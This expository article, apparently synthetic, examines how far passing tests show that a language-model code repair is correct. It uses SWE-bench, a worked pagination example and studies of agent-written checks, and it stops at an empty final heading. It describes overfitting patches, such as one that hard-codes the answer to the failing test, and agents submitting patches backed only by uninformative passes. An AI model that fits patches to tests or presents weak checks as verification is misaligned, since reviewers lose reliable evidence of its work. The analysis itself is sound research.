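# Test-suite authority and regression guards in code repair by language models

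## How language models repair code and what the tests are for

Automated program repair uses software to fix faults in other software. Early systems searched through large numbers of small edits, or solved for an edit that met a set of constraints. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) reports that many of the strongest systems today use large language models, which are programs that learn from text and code and write new text or code on request. Such a system reads a fault report, proposes a change to the code, runs tests and revises the change until the tests pass. Somebody then has to decide whether the change is right, and the test results are usually the main evidence and sometimes the only evidence. Test authority is the extent to which a test result may settle that decision. A regression guard is a test kept with the code so that it fails if wrong behaviour survives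 the change, returns later or appears for the first time.

### Bugs, patches, tests and oracles

A bug is a fault that makes a program behave incorrectly. A patch is a set of edits meant to fix the bug, normally written as a text file that lists the lines to delete and the lines to add.

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected result. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into the input, the program, the output and the oracle, which supplies the expected result. The paper's example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the oracle needs the rule that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400 to check that answer. In code, the comparison is usually an assertion, a line that makes the test fail if a stated condition does not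 hold.

The first three parts are easy to set up. The oracle is hard because most real programs have no list of right answers, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. But an oracle can be partial. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires only one that determines whether a given test should pass or fail on a given version of the code. The paper also notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

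This possible disagreement is the reason to write intended behaviour down. A declared specification is the written statement against which people judge a patch, such as an issue report, a page of documentation or a list of rules. Mughal and Bilal usefully exclude requests such as "decide whether this output is correct", which can produce a verdict, because they do not describe what the program should do.

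### The repair loop

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent combines a language model with tools and a loop in which the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result is added to what the model reads before it chooses again. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example run in which the agent opens the file mentioned in the issue, corrects a comparison operator, runs the tests and outputs a patch. The agent that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* can read, write and edit files, search the code for a pattern, fetch a web page and run shell commands. If an action fails, the error message goes back to the model and the run continues.

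Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. They describe two attempts to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. A number-formatting function was losing precision on decimal numbers, and changing one line was enough to fix it. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times and submitted a patch that worked. An agent running GPT-4 in the same agent framework took almost the same number of actions (36 against 37) and found the right file, but it edited the file repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed to fix the bug. Across all the runs, agents that gathered context before editing and put more of their effort into checking succeeded more often.

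Some of this order comes from the instructions people give the model. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) includes a prompt based on the one from OpenHands, an open agent platform. Its steps are to read the problem, get the project's tests running, find the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the issue, fix the code, and run the script and related tests again. If any test fails, the instruction is to "revise your implementation until all tests pass". The prompt in *Lita* (2025) has similar steps, plus one for unusual inputs, and ends with a command that submits the patch, after which the model cannot continue working on the task.

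In the repair loop, a failing test shows the model that its latest edit was not good enough, and the loop stops when no tests fail.

Some of these tests come with the project and reflect what its developers wanted, while others are written by the agent as it works. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that models vary widely in how often they write tests. On the same 500 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files in 83.6% of its attempts and GPT-5.2 in 2.4%, yet they solved 74.4% and 71.8% of the tasks. Many of the files were closer to probes than to tests, since statements that print a value outnumbered assertions in the five models that wrote enough files to analyse. Chen and colleagues also reran four models with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The number of solved tasks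 changed by at most 13 in 500 for any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment varied only the writing of new files, so it doesn't show how much the project's own tests contribute. It does suggest that an agent testing its patch with its own tests is only weak evidence that the patch is better.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the common benchmark for repair agents, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where developers share code. An issue on GitHub is a bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge into the code.

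Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects in the programming language Python. They kept merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files, and split each of these in two. The edits to test files became the tests for the task. The remaining edits became the reference patch, the developer's own fix. They then ran the tests on the old code, once without the reference patch and once with it, and sorted them by result:

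- A fail-to-pass test fails before the reference patch and passes after it. Another name for it is a reproduction test, since its failure reproduces the bug.
- A pass-to-pass test passes both times. It is there to catch a patch that breaks something that used to work.

The researchers kept a task only if it had at least one fail-to-pass test. They also removed tasks whose tests call a function that first appears in the reference patch, because someone working from the issue alone could not be expected to guess its name. Of the original 90,000 pull requests, 2,294 remained.

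Grading repeats the procedure with the model's patch in place of the developer's. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and returns a patch. The grader restores the old code, adds the developer's tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one older behaviour scores the same as a patch that does nothing.

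The scheme catches mistakes. In one task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, a section heading was formatted incorrectly when a certain setting was on. The model edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, and a test that ran with the setting off exposed the error.

But the amount of testing per task is modest. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a single test often determines whether the bug counts as fixed. The pass-to-pass tests come only from test files that the pull request edited, so they can miss damage in distant parts of the project.

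Later benchmarks keep the scheme but change the tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks from which professional developers screened out vague issues and misleading tests, according to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025). *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists further variants that cover Java and other languages, issues with images, and longer tasks.

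### Visible tests, held-out tests and two meanings of success

A visible test is one whose content or results can influence the patch while the model is still making it. A held-out test is one whose content and results are unavailable until the patch is final. Older repair benchmarks included the test that exposes the bug in the task. Martinez and Franch point out that SWE-bench does not supply such a test, which is closer to ordinary work, where a bug report seldom includes one.

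*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes the SWE-bench suite as hidden. The fail-to-pass tests are, but many pass-to-pass tests were already in the project before the fix, so an agent can open and run them. Keeping the other tests hidden takes some care. Fan and colleagues gave their agent no web search because the issues are public and a search might turn up the developer's fix.

A patch is plausible if it passes a named set of tests, and correct if it does what the declared specification requires on every input the specification covers. If the tests are right, every correct patch is plausible, but a plausible patch may still be wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, show this with a SWE-bench Verified task that required changing how Django's `escape` function formats text. Another function, `urlize`, undoes that formatting before it processes web addresses, so the developer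 changed both. An agent named Trae changed only `escape`. Its patch passed every test because the developer's tests check the output of `escape` but never run `urlize` on it. The problem is wider than this task, since all ten leading agents that Li and colleagues regraded with stronger tests scored lower.

Trae had no access to the tests that revealed the original bug, so it could hardly have fitted its patch to them. It stopped too early, and the tests happened not to cover the part it left out. When tests are visible, a model can also produce a faulty patch that passes by fitting it to the inputs it expects to be checked. An overfitting patch passes the visible tests but violates the declared specification elsewhere.

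### A small example

The difference is easier to see in a function short enough to check by hand. `pages(total, per_page)` computes how many pages are needed to list `total` items with up to `per_page` items on each page. Its declared specification has two rules.

- **C1.** For a `total` of zero or more, the function returns the least whole number p such that p times `per_page` is at least `total`.
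- **C2.** A `per_page` below 1 raises `ValueError`, Python's standard error for an unacceptable value.

The rules leave open what happens when `total` is negative, and they do not fix the wording of the error message. The existing code is this:

```python
def pages(total, per_page):
    if per_page < 1:
        raise ValueError("per_page must be at least 1")
    return total // per_page + 1
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down, so `11 // 5` is 2. The check for C2 is fine. The bug is in the last line, which always adds a page.

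Dividing `total` by `per_page` gives a whole-number quotient q and a remainder r, and the code always returns q + 1. This is correct when r is above 0, because the leftover items need a page of their own. When r is 0, the items fill exactly q pages and the code returns one page too many. Among the inputs that C1 covers, the function is therefore wrong exactly when `total` is a multiple of `per_page`. This includes a `total` of zero, for which the code returns one page and C1 requires none.

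The model can see two tests:

```python
assert pages(10, 5) == 2   # fails on the buggy code, which returns 3
assert pages(11, 5) == 3   # passes on the buggy code
```

Now take three candidate patches. Each leaves the C2 check alone and replaces only the last line.

```python
# Candidate A
return (total + per_page - 1) // per_page

# Candidate B
if total == 10 and per_page == 5:
    return 2
return total // per_page + 1

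# Candidate C
if total <= 2 * per_page:
    return total // per_page
return total // per_page + 1
```

All three pass both tests:

| Code | `pages(10, 5)`, expected 2 | `pages(11, 5)`, expected 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 10 // 5 + 1 = 3, fails | 11 // 5 + 1 = 3, passes |
| Candidate A | 14 // 5 = 2, passes | 15 // 5 = 3, passes |
| Candidate B | special case gives 2, passes | 11 // 5 + 1 = 3, passes |
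| Candidate C | 10 is at most 10, so 10 // 5 = 2, passes | 11 is above 10, so 11 // 5 + 1 = 3, passes |

Candidate A is correct because it rounds the division up, as C1 requires. Adding `per_page - 1` before dividing raises the result to the next whole number when there is a remainder and has no effect when there is none.

Candidate B hard-codes the answer to the failing test and keeps the bug everywhere else. With 5 items to a page, it returns 5 pages for 20 items, but C1 requires 4. Candidate C looks more like an honest attempt, but it separates 10 from 11 by size, although the relevant difference is that 5 divides only 10. It also returns 5 pages for 20 items, and it introduces a new error by returning 1 page for 7 items, where the buggy code correctly returned 2.

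Anyone who reads the three versions next to the rules can tell that B and C are overfitting patches, but the test results do not distinguish them from A. Suppose a reviewer has the two rules, the two tests and a message that both tests pass, but has not read the patch. How much does that message support the belief that the patch is correct?

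## What a passing test suite can and cannot establish

The message that both tests pass tells the reviewer of `pages` about two inputs. To conclude that the patch is correct, the reviewer needs three more premises:

- The expected values are right.
- The tests really ran on the patched code and made the comparisons they appear to make.
- The inputs in the tests stand for the inputs that nobody tried.

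For `pages`, the reviewer can check the expected values against C1 by hand. In real projects, expected values are sometimes wrong, and a pass is then no evidence that the code is correct. The premise about running matters because a test file that the test runner never picks up also produces no failures, so the SWE-bench grader counts a missing result as a failure. Candidates B and C violate the last premise.

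The test oracle problem is the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, covers ways to automate that judgement. One is metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs for related inputs and so needs no list of right answers. For example, doubling both `total` and `per_page` should leave the number of pages unchanged. This check catches Candidate B, which gives 2 pages for 10 items at 5 to a page but 3 pages for 20 items at 10 to a page. It misses Candidate C. It also misses the original bug, because the buggy code is wrong by the same amount both times. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats all oracles as heuristics that are useful for making decisions but sometimes misleading.

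A failing test can show that a patch is wrong with fewer assumptions than a passing test needs to show that it is right. On the test `pages(20, 5) == 4`, candidates B and C return 5, but C1 requires 4, so both patches are wrong. To conclude this, the reviewer had to trust the expected value and the test run, but did not have to assume anything about other inputs. Passing the test would have shown only that the patch was correct for that input. The 1997 survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, opens with Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 claim that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He meant it as an argument against relying on tests at all. The claim is slightly too strong, because in some cases passing does show that there are no bugs.

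### When passing is conclusive

The simple case is a small, finite set of inputs. Suppose the rest of the program calls `pages` only with totals from 0 to 100 and page sizes from 1 to 20. A computer can quickly try all 2,020 pairs. C1 can supply the expected values if we count p upwards from 0 until p times `per_page` reaches `total`. The specification is then also a program, and testing compares the two programs on examples, which is how Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) describe testing against an executable specification. A patch that agrees with the specification on all 2,020 pairs is correct for every call the program makes.

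Testing every possible input quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A 64-bit integer has 2^64 possible values, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. According to *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a reference guide to software engineering, a complete set of tests is practically infinite, so testers have to choose a subset according to risk.

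In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved that a properly structured subset of the possible tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their proof uses test criteria, which are rules for when a set of tests counts as thorough, such as "run every statement at least once". A criterion is reliable if the program either passes every test set that satisfies it or fails every one. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion reveals it. If a criterion is both reliable and valid, a program that passes one satisfying test set has no errors, because an error would make it fail at least one such set (by validity) and therefore all of them (by reliability).

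That argument depends almost entirely on its definitions. According to Zhu and colleagues, Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid, and Weyuker and Ostrand showed in 1980 that for any given program a criterion is always at least one of the two. The second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a criterion whose test sets all miss the same error still gives consistent verdicts and is therefore reliable. To tell whether it is also valid, a tester would have to know where the errors are, and would then have little need for the tests.

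Tests can run all of the code and still miss a bug. If we add a third test to the two visible ones, checking that `pages(10, 0)` raises `ValueError`, the three tests run every statement, branch and path in Candidate B. They all pass, but the function is still wrong for almost every exact multiple. Goodenough and Gerhart used their own examples to show that covering all statements or paths is usually not enough.

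Budd and Angluin (1982) used a more limited notion, which Zhu and colleagues call local correctness. It is defined over a neighbourhood, a stated set of programs that includes the one under test. A test set is adequate for the neighbourhood if, for every member that behaves differently from the program under test, at least one test input makes the two give different outputs. If the neighbourhood contains a correct program and the program under test passes an adequate test set, the two programs must be equivalent.

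`pages` has a neighbourhood for which the two visible tests are adequate. Suppose the reviewer knows that the patch only adds some whole number k to `total` in the last line:

```python
return (total + k) // per_page + 1
```

The test `pages(10, 5) == 2` passes only if k is from −5 to −1, and `pages(11, 5) == 3` passes only if k is from −1 to 3. Only k = −1 passes both, and with that value the function meets C1 for every input. These two tests cannot separate Candidate A from Candidate B, but they are conclusive here because the reviewer knows the form of the patch from a source other than the test results.

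Mutation testing applies the same idea to ordinary programs. A tool plants small faults in the code, such as swapping one comparison operator for another, and counts how many of the altered programs the tests catch. According to Zhu and colleagues, the method assumes that competent programmers write code that is close to correct and that tests that catch simple faults usually catch complex ones too. Offutt's experiments supported the second assumption for pairs of planted faults, but the link to complex real faults remained unclear. Neither assumption obviously carries over to patches by language models, whose faults can be more than a single wrong symbol, as with Candidate B's special case and Trae's failure to edit `urlize` at all.

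Testers can also use an adequacy criterion as a stopping rule, to decide when the tests have exercised enough. The repair loop has no such rule, and a single weak test is enough to stop it if the code passes.

### What random tests would show

Random sampling can quantify the evidence from passing tests even when nobody can test every input or show that a correct result on one input implies correct results on similar inputs. Let q be the share of inputs on which the patch is wrong. A test on a randomly chosen input passes with probability 1 − q, so n independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − q)^n.

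Fifty passes without a failure put an upper limit on q, the fraction of inputs on which the patch is wrong. Setting (1 − q)^50 equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 0.058. If the patch were wrong on more than 5.8% of inputs, fifty straight passes would happen less than 5% of the time, which is what it means to say that q is below 5.8% with 95% confidence. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 299 passing tests, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. Random tests are therefore likely to miss rare faults. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 passes 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time.

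The probability that q is below the limit depends on what one believed about the patch before testing it, so "95% confidence" does not mean that this probability is 95%. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine random test results with the distribution of inputs and prior assumptions about the software. In the simplest case, where every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing, the expected value of q after n passes is 1/(n + 2), or 1.9% after fifty passes.

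The distribution of inputs also matters. If a website always shows 5 items per page, the original bug in `pages` affects one total in five, and ten random totals all miss it about 11% of the time. At 50 items per page, the bug affects one total in fifty, and ten random totals all miss it about 82% of the time. The code is the same in both cases, so q depends on both the code and how it is used.

Developers do not pick test inputs at random. A developer who knows that division goes wrong at exact multiples will test an exact multiple, which is more useful than a dozen random tests. Tests based on earlier failures have the same advantage. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that well-chosen tests find known kinds of bug far more often than the formula suggests.

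Chosen tests can miss cases their author did not consider. The binary search in Java's standard library computed a midpoint by adding two positions and halving the sum, which overflowed for large enough arrays. Amrollahi and colleagues note that the fault survived for nearly a decade because no test used inputs that large, so more tests of the usual size would not have exposed it. Other faults depend on more than the inputs. A log that writes a record and its index in separate steps is damaged only if the power fails between them, and ordinary tests let both steps finish.

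The formula also assumes that the patch was finished before anybody drew the tests. In a repair loop, the model may have seen the tests first and fitted the patch to them. Candidate B, for example, is certain to pass its special-cased test no matter how large q is. Nobody drew SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests at random, and many of them were open to the agent while it worked, so the median task's 51 tests don't justify the limit of about 5.7% on q that the formula would give.

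### How many candidates were correct to begin with

Even a good suite gives weak assurance if most of the patches it checks are wrong. Suppose a suite passes 98% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 candidate patches with two different starting shares of correct patches. The pass rates and starting shares are invented for illustration.

| | 30% of candidates correct | 5% of candidates correct |
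|---|---|---|
| Correct patches that pass | 294 of 300 | 49 of 50 |
| Wrong patches that pass | 70 of 700 | 95 of 950 |
| All patches that pass | 364 | 144 |
| Share of passing patches that are correct | 294 / 364 = 0.81 | 49 / 144 = 0.34 |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A pass multiplies the odds that the patch is correct by 0.98 / 0.10, or 9.8, for easy and hard bugs alike. But few attempts at a hard bug are correct, so the odds start very low and are still low after a pass. For a passing patch to be 95% likely to be correct, the suite could let through at most about 2.2% of wrong patches when 30% of candidates are correct, and about 0.27% when 5% are.

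The reviewer seldom knows any of these rates. A second passing suite justifies multiplying by 9.8 again only if wrong patches that pass the first suite are no more likely than other wrong patches to pass the second, but people who write tests after reading the same issue will often overlook the same thing.

Failing the suite is also evidence about a patch, and stronger evidence than passing it. If 30% of the 1,000 candidate patches are correct, 636 fail, and only 6 of those (less than 1%) are correct. That share would be zero if every test were valid, but the suite in the example rejects 2% of correct patches.

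### Searching until something passes

When a repair system tries many candidate patches, the share that are correct before testing can be very small. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured this share for SPR and Prophet, two systems that predate language models. Both systems picked suspicious statements in the faulty program, applied fixed kinds of edits to them and ran the tests on each result. SPR ordered the candidates by hand-written rules, and Prophet ordered them by a statistical model of human-written patches.

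Long and Rinard's study used 69 real defects in eight large open-source programs. They varied how many statements two repair systems could edit and which edits the systems could make, which gave 16 settings for each defect and 1,104 search spaces in total. For 45 of the defects, no search space contained a correct patch. For the other 24, they ran both systems at every setting for up to 12 hours and inspected the patches that passed the tests.

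Defects had fewer than two correct patches on average, but usually had hundreds to a thousand plausible ones. At its standard setting, SPR generated 2,558 plausible patches for the programs other than PHP, and 8 were correct. For PHP, 15 of 197 plausible patches were correct, including every plausible patch for three defects. PHP had 8,471 tests, about ten times as many as any other program in the set. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's stronger test suite, which seems right, though the programs also differ in other ways.

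The system's edits partly explain this. One kind adds a condition that a variable equals some constant, which the system takes from values it recorded while running the failing tests. Such edits tend to produce patches like Candidate B.

Searching a larger space of possible edits could make the results worse. Outside PHP, the largest space contained correct patches for 11 defects, against 6 at the standard setting, but the number of defects for which Prophet found the correct patch first dropped from 5 to 2. The larger space took longer to test, and a wrong patch that passed often came up before the correct one. The ordering of candidates helped a great deal. At the standard setting, Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for 15 of the 19 defects whose search space contained a correct patch, so much of its success in selecting correct patches came from information outside the test suite.

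These ratios predate repair by language models. A language model proposes a few candidates that resemble code people write, rather than listing every edit of a given kind, and it can read the issue, so we should not expect hundreds of wrong plausible patches for each correct one. Long and Rinard's advice to use information beyond the tests applies better to language models than their ratios do.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) applies this argument to sampling many answers from a language model and keeping one that passes. Suppose that each new attempt is correct and passes with probability a, and is wrong and passes with probability b. The chance that the first passing attempt is correct is a / (a + b), however many attempts it takes. With the suite from the table and 30% of candidates correct, that is 0.294 / 0.364, or 0.81 again.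 More attempts therefore make it easier to find a passing answer, but that answer is no more likely to be correct.

Stroebl and colleagues studied code generation, in which models write short functions from a description, rather than repair. They took at least 200 samples per task from each model on the benchmark HumanEval and 50 on a similar one, MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to decide which passing answers were correct. Weaker models produced more false acceptances, meaning wrong answers that passed the original tests. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not match the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o, the strong model in the comparison.

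In practice, the share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks got passing answers early, leaving the hard ones, where wrong answers are more common. The researchers then gave each correct answer a benefit of 1 and each false acceptance a penalty. With the penalty set at 4, all four models in that comparison did best with five attempts or fewer. This is because, at that penalty, accepting a passing answer is worthwhile only if it is correct more than 80% of the time. The 0.81 in the table is just above that threshold, and the 0.34 is far below it.

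This finding has limits. For some model families, the share of false acceptances rose slowly and the best number of attempts was much higher, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Some of the false acceptances involved unusual inputs, such as an empty list, that the task description did not cover, so calling those answers wrong is debatable. The ceiling also applies to independent attempts, and the study did not examine agents that read a failure message and revise their patch. That feedback could raise the share of correct patches or steer the model towards fitting the tests.

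Both benchmarks have since lost most of their use. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, leading models now score 95% or more on them, and most of the remaining error comes from faults in the benchmarks. The measured curves are therefore out of date, but the formula a / (a + b) does not depend on the model. The criticised practice is also still common. *TestJack* (2026) describes nearly all coding benchmarks as accepting a submission if it passes a suite fixed at release. People who try to strengthen those suites mostly write the extra tests before seeing any submission, so they have to guess where agents will go wrong.

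### Proofs in place of tests

Amrollahi and colleagues argued in 2026 that stronger test suites are not enough and that coding benchmarks should require proofs. Each task would come with a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the code must do. The model would submit code and a proof that the code meets the specification on every input, and a small, fixed program would check the proof. They use Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

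Any finite test suite leaves some inputs out, and a program that passes can still misbehave on those. If a sound proof checker accepts a proof of the program, the program is certain to meet its formal specification on every input. Some correct programs may never get a proof, because the search runs out of time or the logic is too weak to prove them correct.

Their main experiment again tested function-level code generation, using 189 Lean tasks from the Verina benchmark and 153 from VeriBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote the functions. If a function passed its tests, the model that wrote it had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove it wrong. The models proved 15% and 19% of all their functions correct on Verina, and under 1% on VeriBench. Between 28% and 60% of functions, depending on the model and benchmark, passed the tests but were proved neither correct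 nor wrong.

No function that passed its tests was proved wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the undecided functions are probably correct and say that they were not estimating how often tests accept wrong code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against tests. It mainly shows how hard it was for these two models to write proofs, and the researchers accept that a stronger prover would leave fewer functions undecided.

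The evidence about repair is separate and smaller, covering six SWE-bench bugs, two each from the Python libraries SymPy, scikit-learn and Astropy. The researchers wrote a formal property for each bug based on its GitHub issue. In every case, the buggy code passed the project's test suite but violated the formal property, which the developer's fix satisfied. That suite must be the one from before the fix, since every SWE-bench task includes at least one test that fails on the old code. The researchers chose the six for clarity from about twenty attempts, so the results show that the method can work on such bugs, but not how often it would.

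One of the SymPy bugs concerned derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no item in its original place. The old code compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original. Given [2, 1], it would accept the unchanged list, because both positions differ from the sorted list [1, 2]. The formal property requires every position in an accepted rearrangement to differ from the original.

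A function that rejects everything also satisfies that property. Amrollahi and colleagues point this out and explain that they wanted only to separate the bug from its fix. But if the property were used to decide which patches to accept, a patch that disabled the feature would pass.

The main reply to the proposal is that a proof is only as good as its formal specification. For `pages`, a small omission from the specification would let the bug through. If C1 required enough pages to hold all the items, but not the smallest such number, the original buggy code would meet it, because one page too many still holds all the items. A proof checker would then correctly accept a proof that the code meets C1, despite the bug.

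Amrollahi and colleagues list further ways to fail, including specifications that any program satisfies and mismatches between the original language and its model in Lean. Such mismatches matter for repair because a proof about a Lean version of some Python code establishes nothing directly about the Python if the translation is wrong. Test results depend on a similar premise, that the tests really ran on the patched code.

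They answer that a written specification is easier to review than a test suite because it states the intended property in one place, while a suite only illustrates it with examples. They want language models to help draft the specifications and human experts to review each one when the benchmark is built. The models' drafting needs supervision. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025), a position paper about mathematics rather than code, warns against leaving models to judge how accurately they translate informal statements into formal ones, since evidence suggests that the accuracy estimates are widely inflated.

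Proofs cannot yet check code that spans many files, keeps state or runs several tasks at once, and much of SWE-bench is like that. Amrollahi and colleagues do not propose abandoning tests. For most repairs, the choice is still between stronger and weaker test suites. Someone also has to decide what the patch should do before a test or a proof can check it.

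## What one passing test says about the bug

A passing test supports a patch only to the extent that a wrong patch would have failed it. A reviewer can always compare the result with that of a patch that changes nothing. The buggy version of `pages` fails `pages(10, 5) == 2` and passes `pages(11, 5) == 3`. If a patched version passes both tests, only the first result is evidence about the bug, because the original code already passed the second test.

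In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) took the checks that a repair agent chose to run while it worked and reran each one on the buggy code, the agent's patched code and the code with the reference patch. The first run shows whether the test could have detected the bug, and the third shows whether the developer's own fix would pass.

### Replaying a test on three versions

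From the agent's first edit to the program onwards, Xu and Wu's software recorded every command the agent ran, along with its output and the exact state of the files at that moment. A classifier then picked out the commands that checked something: runs of the project's own tests, pass-or-fail scripts the agent had written, and probes that print a value for the model to read. The classifier agreed with a human labeller on 92.8% of 111 sampled commands.

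The next step separates test edits from code edits. By the time an agent runs a check, it has usually changed the program and may also have added test files, scripts or sample data. The replay applies only the test edits to the buggy version, since the code edits would bring in the agent's fix. The test edits are needed because they contain the test being run. If the agent ran one of the project's existing tests unchanged, there are no test edits to apply, and the replay uses the same command.

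Each check then runs once on each version, in a fresh copy of the software environment. Xu and Wu set some of the results aside:

- checks that did not pass when the agent first ran them
- flaky checks, which passed for the agent but failed when repeated on the same patched code
- checks that could not run properly on the buggy or reference version, for example because they import a function that exists only in the agent's patch

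The remaining passes are comparable, and each gets one of four roles. A pass is bug-discriminating if the buggy code fails the test and the reference patch passes it. It is candidate-specific if both fail, regression-only if both pass, and misleading if the buggy code passes and the reference patch fails. The table gives an example of each from `pages`, with Candidate A as the reference patch.

| Role | Test | Buggy code | Patched code | Reference patch |
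|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-discriminating | `pages(10, 5) == 2` | returns 3, fails | Candidate B returns 2, passes | returns 2, passes |
| Candidate-specific | `pages(7, 5) == 1` | returns 2, fails | Candidate C returns 1, passes | returns 2, fails |
| Regression-only | `pages(11, 5) == 3` | returns 3, passes | Candidate B returns 3, passes | returns 3, passes |
| Misleading | `pages(15, 5) == 4` | returns 4, passes | Candidate B returns 4, passes | returns 3, fails |

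The roles describe tests, so passing a bug-discriminating test does not show that a patch is correct. Candidate B passes one even though it is an overfitting patch.

A candidate-specific pass doesn't prove that the patch is bad, either. The expected value in the table is wrong because C1 requires two pages for 7 items. But the rules leave open what to return for a negative `total`, so a correct patch could return 0 for every one. That patch would then have a candidate-specific pass on the test `pages(-10, 5) == 0`, which fails on both the buggy code (which returns −1) and Candidate A (which returns −2).

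The expected value in the misleading test is the buggy code's output. Someone could have written the test by running that code on 15 items and copying down the answer.

A reference patch is available here only because benchmark tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed. Someone repairing a new bug has no reference patch but can still rerun a test on the buggy code. The result separates bug-discriminating and candidate-specific passes from the rest, but does not distinguish between those two.

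### How often a pass is uninformative

Xu and Wu ran an agent based on gpt-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, on 110 tasks. Half came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, a collection of issues filed after the model's training data ends. They planned six runs per task and lost 17 to infrastructure failures, which left 643 runs with 3,730 recorded checks.

Of these checks, 2,548 were comparable passes: 1,007 bug-discriminating, 370 candidate-specific, 1,141 regression-only and 30 misleading. The buggy code would have passed the regression-only and misleading checks too, so 46.0% of the comparable passes carried no information about whether the bug was fixed.

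A regression-only pass is still useful because it shows that the patch has not broken the behaviour the test checks. But it is a problem if an agent has only passes of this kind. In the baseline runs, the agent received no extra messages. In 23.8% of these runs, it submitted a patch and had at least one comparable pass, but no pass on a test that the buggy code fails. In 72.9%, it had at least one pass on a test that the buggy code fails.

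These figures have errors in both directions. They exclude checks run before the first edit, including any script that reproduced the bug at the start, unless the agent ran it again later. Xu and Wu accept that this could make the uninformative share too high. On the other hand, the 46.0% may understate the problem, because it covers all 643 runs, and in about two-thirds of them the agent received messages meant to improve its checks. The 23.8% is also too low, because it does not count agents whose only evidence was a candidate-specific pass, like Candidate C's on 7 items, as lacking evidence.

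The evidence roles carry some information about the outcome. Xu and Wu fitted a statistical model to predict which runs would solve their task. With only background facts about the task, the model ranked a solved run above an unsolved one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the evidence roles raised this to 69%.

### Tests that check very little

The simplest way to write a test that passes on every version is to leave out the assertion. A test that calls `pages(10, 5)` and ignores the result fails only if the call raises an error, so the buggy code, the reference patch and all three candidates pass it.

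*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) looked for assertions in the test code that five coding agents contributed to public projects. The sample was 86,156 sets of changes to test files, from 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 projects. Not all of these pull requests were repairs; many added features.

A program searched the added lines for the assertion patterns of common testing tools and sorted each set of changes into one of eight categories. Five categories are considered weak: no assertion, or only checks that a value exists, that a condition is true, that the code made a certain call, or that the output matches a saved copy. The strong categories cover tests that compare values, check errors, types or contents, or combine such checks. By this measure, 80.2% of the sets of changes had weak assertions or none.

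That number probably overstates the problem. The program read only the lines that an agent added, so a small edit to a file full of good assertions could count as having none. In new test files, where every line is an added line, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also accounted for 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure largely reflects one agent. The data end in July 2025, and current agents may write better tests. Even so, the range for new files suggests that a new test file is poor evidence that anything has been checked.

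Banik and colleagues point out that a strong assertion can still be wrong. The misleading test `pages(15, 5) == 4` compares values, so it would fall into a strong category. Discovering that it supports the bug requires a replay or a person who reads it alongside C1.

### Giving the agent the result of the replay

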